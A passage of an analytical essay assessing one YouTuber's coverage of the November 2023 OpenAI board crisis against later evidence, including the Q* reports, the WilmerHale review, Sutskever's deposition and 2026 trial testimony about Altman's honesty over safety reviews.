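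Several days before Wolfe published the two-forces account, *Altman Out* had also raised a good objection to it. Aleksander Madry, who had led OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks for about three weeks, was among those who resigned after the firing. The narrator says it is strange that he left if this was a victory for safety: "It's not just the safety people versus the accelerationists." The second video quotes Shear's denial and treats it as a return to the original complaint about honesty. It suggests that Altman may have been less than candid about his plan to raise money for a company making AI chips. That was also speculation, but it at least addressed what the board had said.

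Read's guide is the closest match to Wolfe's newsletter. It came out the same day and was also written for people who did not follow AI closely, but it runs to about 5,700 words and ends with a list of nine articles for further reading. Read is hardly neutral, since he finds the affair funny, doubts that AI threatens humanity and calls Altman "a kind of dull mind". But he includes Sutskever's reversal, Shear's denial and the directors' ties to effective altruism, and he points out that OpenAI's mission was to build AGI quickly while fearing what it might do. The company therefore had people at every level who leaned toward speed and others who leaned toward caution.

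He also connects the safety explanation to the board's complaint. He writes that "I kinda don't trust him" may be a poor reason to fire someone from an ordinary job, but is good enough if the directors believe the person is building something that could become uncontrollable. On this view, the board needed no specific disagreement about safety, because doubts about Altman's honesty were already a safety problem. Wolfe could not have made this connection in the Thanksgiving newsletter, because he never mentions there that the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour.

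## After the return: the Q* report, later testimony and Wolfe's 2026 video

Within days of Altman's return, the press reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough called Q* shortly before the firing. Wolfe told his viewers that nobody had confirmed the story, and later evidence supports his caution. In 2024, a law firm that reviewed the firing concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman. In 2025 and 2026, some of his former colleagues described under oath what they thought he had lied about, including safety reviews.

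### The Q* letter

In the weekly round-up, Wolfe starts with The Information's report that OpenAI had built a model able to solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. He then covers the letter, which Reuters reported a day later, in which several staff researchers had supposedly told the directors about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Wolfe also passes on speculation that the board fired Altman because it did not want him to commercialise something so powerful.

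He also reads out the weak points in the Reuters report. Its two sources were anonymous, its reporters had not seen the letter, the staff who wrote the letter did not reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Wolfe considers both news outlets fairly credible, but he calls the story "sort of hearsay" and compares it to something a friend of a friend told their mom. He says this is why he has not made a full video about Q*. This was a clear improvement on a week earlier, when he published his own guess about the firing within 20 minutes of hearing the news.

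He then turns to a report in The Verge and sums it up as "a denial from OpenAI", which combines statements from two sources. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed only that Murati had told staff the letter led to the firing, saying she had described the media reports to staff without commenting on their accuracy. An unnamed person made the much stronger claim that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. That person contradicted two other anonymous sources, and viewers had no good way to tell which account was right.

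Later evidence favours The Verge's source. None of the reasons the law firm, Sutskever or Toner later gave for the firing involves Q*. Sutskever also testified, in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a letter cannot have given him the idea, though it might have hurried the directors.

### From school mathematics to encryption

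Wolfe is less careful about what Q* might be able to do. Reuters's source had said it could do mathematics at the level of a grade-school student, and Wolfe expects viewers to wonder why that would worry anyone. He answers that language models had been poor at mathematics, that a system that could learn it might keep improving, and that a good enough one could decrypt the passwords and financial data people send over the web. He calls this "a gross oversimplification", but in the same sentence describes the implications as "huge and very scary".

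The argument fails because being able to do sums doesn't imply being able to break codes. Take RSA, one of the systems that protect web traffic. Its user picks two very large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n = p × q. Anyone can use n to lock a message. Unlocking it takes another number, which is easy to calculate from p and q but, as far as anyone knew in 2023, impractical to calculate from n alone. In a common version of RSA, n has 617 digits. A computer can multiply the two primes in a fraction of a second, but with the best methods known in 2023, all the ordinary computers in the world could not have recovered them from n in a human lifetime.

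Ordinary computers already do billions of arithmetic operations a second, almost without error, and still cannot factor n in any useful time, so poor arithmetic was never the obstacle. Q* would have needed a far faster method than mathematicians had found in decades of looking, and such a method may not exist. Not all encryption depends on prime numbers, either. AES, which scrambles much of the data itself, uses a secret key of at least 128 bits, so an attacker trying every key would have at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ to try.

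A system that solves unseen school problems can choose and carry out a few familiar steps. That was progress for a language model in 2023, and researchers had reason to be excited about where it might lead, but it was very weak evidence that the same system would soon discover new attacks on ciphers.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Wolfe's general worry about AI and encryption was therefore reasonable. But the companies made these findings three years after the board crisis, with newer models, so the findings do not show that Q* could break any cipher in 2023 or that the directors feared it would.

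### What the directors held against Altman

The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings. It did not publish the report itself, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) points out.

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They blamed the firing on a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. According to OpenAI, they found that the directors had not acted over concerns about unsafe or insecure products, overly fast development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. They also concluded that the board's announcement had accurately given its reasons. These findings count against Wolfe's first-day guess, which depends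 on the complaint about candour being a cover for something else, and against his later account of commerce clashing with safety. They agree with what Shear had said the week of the firing.

OpenAI's summary does not clear Altman of dishonesty, and it gives no example of anything he told the directors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm criticised them for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. The committee also reported to a board created by the deal for Altman's return, and it used the findings to endorse that deal. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been too far removed from the review to judge it.

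More detail emerged through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. On 1 October 2025, his lawyers questioned Sutskever about a 52-page memo Sutskever had sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner before the firing. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever told the lawyers he had thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

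Several of Sutskever's examples were about management. He said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand from Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. An indecisive manager could do some of this without lying, and OpenAI's lawyer pressed Sutskever on that point.

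Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also told Sutskever that Lightcap had told her Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever did not check this with Lightcap. Asked why he had not spoken to several people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

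Sutskever's criticism of Altman is more believable because he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive.

When the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She had nonetheless wanted him back in November 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she was worried about the company "completely blowing up", which may explain why.

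Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for the firing. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said the starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his worries.

Altman rejected the accusation. He denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that people he had done business with called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his colleagues.

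### Honesty about safety

Some of the alleged lies were about safety. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board, as Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

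Sutskever appears to have described the same episode in his memo, in a section where he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought. But Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about it, and he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is better evidence because Altman was talking to her.

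Musk's side made the bigger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, who said a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, so his opinion is not evidence that they were true.

The directors had a similar complaint about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. Toner had told some of this story on a podcast in 2024, so she did not invent it for the trial. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)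 presents the launch as part of a wider pattern of secrecy.

Two other former directors supported her. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over the release, although she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch. It also reports that Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed. The lie was not directly about safety, but it could have led to the removal of one of the board members most interested in safety.

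Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety panel had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Campbell was not a director, and her example is about Microsoft's conduct, so it supports the view that OpenAI's safeguards were weak more than it supports any particular account of the firing.

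WilmerHale's finding and this testimony can both be true. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but they had to rely on Altman to tell them when OpenAI was releasing a model and whether anyone had reviewed it. They could not do their job if they could not believe him, however safe GPT-4 Turbo was. Toner also told the court that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut test for safety. The lack of such a test makes honest reporting from executives more important.

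The commerce-against-safety account in Wolfe's Thanksgiving newsletter covers part of this, since pressure to release products is a plausible reason for an executive to want to skip a review. But Wolfe had described two camps that sincerely disagreed about what was best for OpenAI, while the witnesses said the chief executive had misled them.

### How much effective altruism mattered

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used part of Sutskever's deposition to highlight Toner's connections. Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, was long associated with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is at Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

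Sutskever said that over the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. A call with Anthropic's leaders followed. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

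Sutskever also confirmed a version of one of the staff letter's allegations. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think it was true then.

These episodes are the best evidence that effective altruism mattered. At least one director with ties to the movement was willing to see OpenAI fail or pass to a rival whose leaders had links to the same circle. But the merger talks came after the firing, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company, so the talks are weak evidence of why the board acted. D'Angelo, who had no established tie to the movement, did not oppose the merger.

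Sun (2025), in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, argues the opposite: "The crisis wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." Sutskever's part in the firing fits this view better. He thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures earlier in 2023 created one. This weakens the account, summarised by Gwern, in which an effort to push effective altruists out of OpenAI helped turn him against Altman.

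The movement may well have influenced what Toner and McCauley thought OpenAI's mission required. It does not explain Sutskever's vote, which they needed.

### Wolfe's video on the trial texts

No transcript of Wolfe's 2026 video, *OpenAI CHAOS Exposed In Leaked Texts At Trial*, has been found. The only account found is a short machine-written summary with three quotations, so any description of the video is tentative. According to that summary, Wolfe focuses on how disorganised everyone was. He goes through messages between Altman and Murati, including an exchange in which Altman asks whether things are "directionally good or bad" and Murati replies that they are "directionally very bad". He takes the texts as a sign of immature leadership and poor crisis management.

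The summary dates the messages to the day of the firing, which may be wrong. In another quoted line, Altman seems to ask whether the board is convinced about firing him "or some new thing". That question makes more sense later in the weekend, when he was negotiating to come back.

Wolfe makes Microsoft's Satya Nadella the hero of the video, saying he "was like the adult who came in" and told everybody to cool down. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella also testified that he had needed to be the adult in the room, called the affair "amateur city" and said the board never explained the firing to him. Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, so he had a strong interest in a quick settlement. He was a good witness to the confusion, but he could only guess at the directors' reasons, suggesting "jealousies or communications or what have you".

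Nothing in the summary suggests that Wolfe returned to his 2023 explanations or discussed the memo, the safety panel or the non-profit, but a summary this short could easily have missed a few minutes on any of them. If the summary reflects his emphasis accurately, he used the trial mainly to retell the drama of the five days, even though the trial had also produced the best evidence yet about what caused them.

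His regular news coverage that month focused on other topics. Recall's *AI News* (2026), a machine-written summary of one of his round-ups, is almost entirely about new tools. It describes Murati as the founder of Thinking Machines Lab, whose new voice model Wolfe admires, and as someone who left OpenAI after Altman's "brief departure". The jury had watched her testimony about Altman's honesty earlier that month.

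The YouTube channel AI in Context also told the story to a general audience in a 2026 video. The channel is run by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism. The video spends more than half an hour going through the crisis day by day, with flashbacks to OpenAI's founding. Video Highlight's *You should, unfortunately, be worried about Sam Altman* lists chapters called "The Kill Switch", "What Ilya Saw" and "The Dossier", and summarises an explanation of how the non-profit controlled the commercial company. Wolfe's surviving work from November 2023 has no comparable explanation of why OpenAI's founders gave the board that power.

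The makers treat the crisis as a test of whether anyone can hold an AI company's leaders to account. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours says OpenAI's checks on power worked "not that well" and directs viewers to a page of actions they can take. The video is advocacy, as its title makes clear, and 80,000 Hours has roots in the same movement as two of the directors Altman defeated. The makers approached several former directors and senior executives but did not get interviews with them.

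80,000 Hours gives no view count for the Altman video, and none was found for Wolfe's. The first three videos on the 80,000 Hours channel passed 16 million combined views in the channel's first 11 months, so a detailed account of AI governance could plausibly reach an audience as large as Wolfe's.
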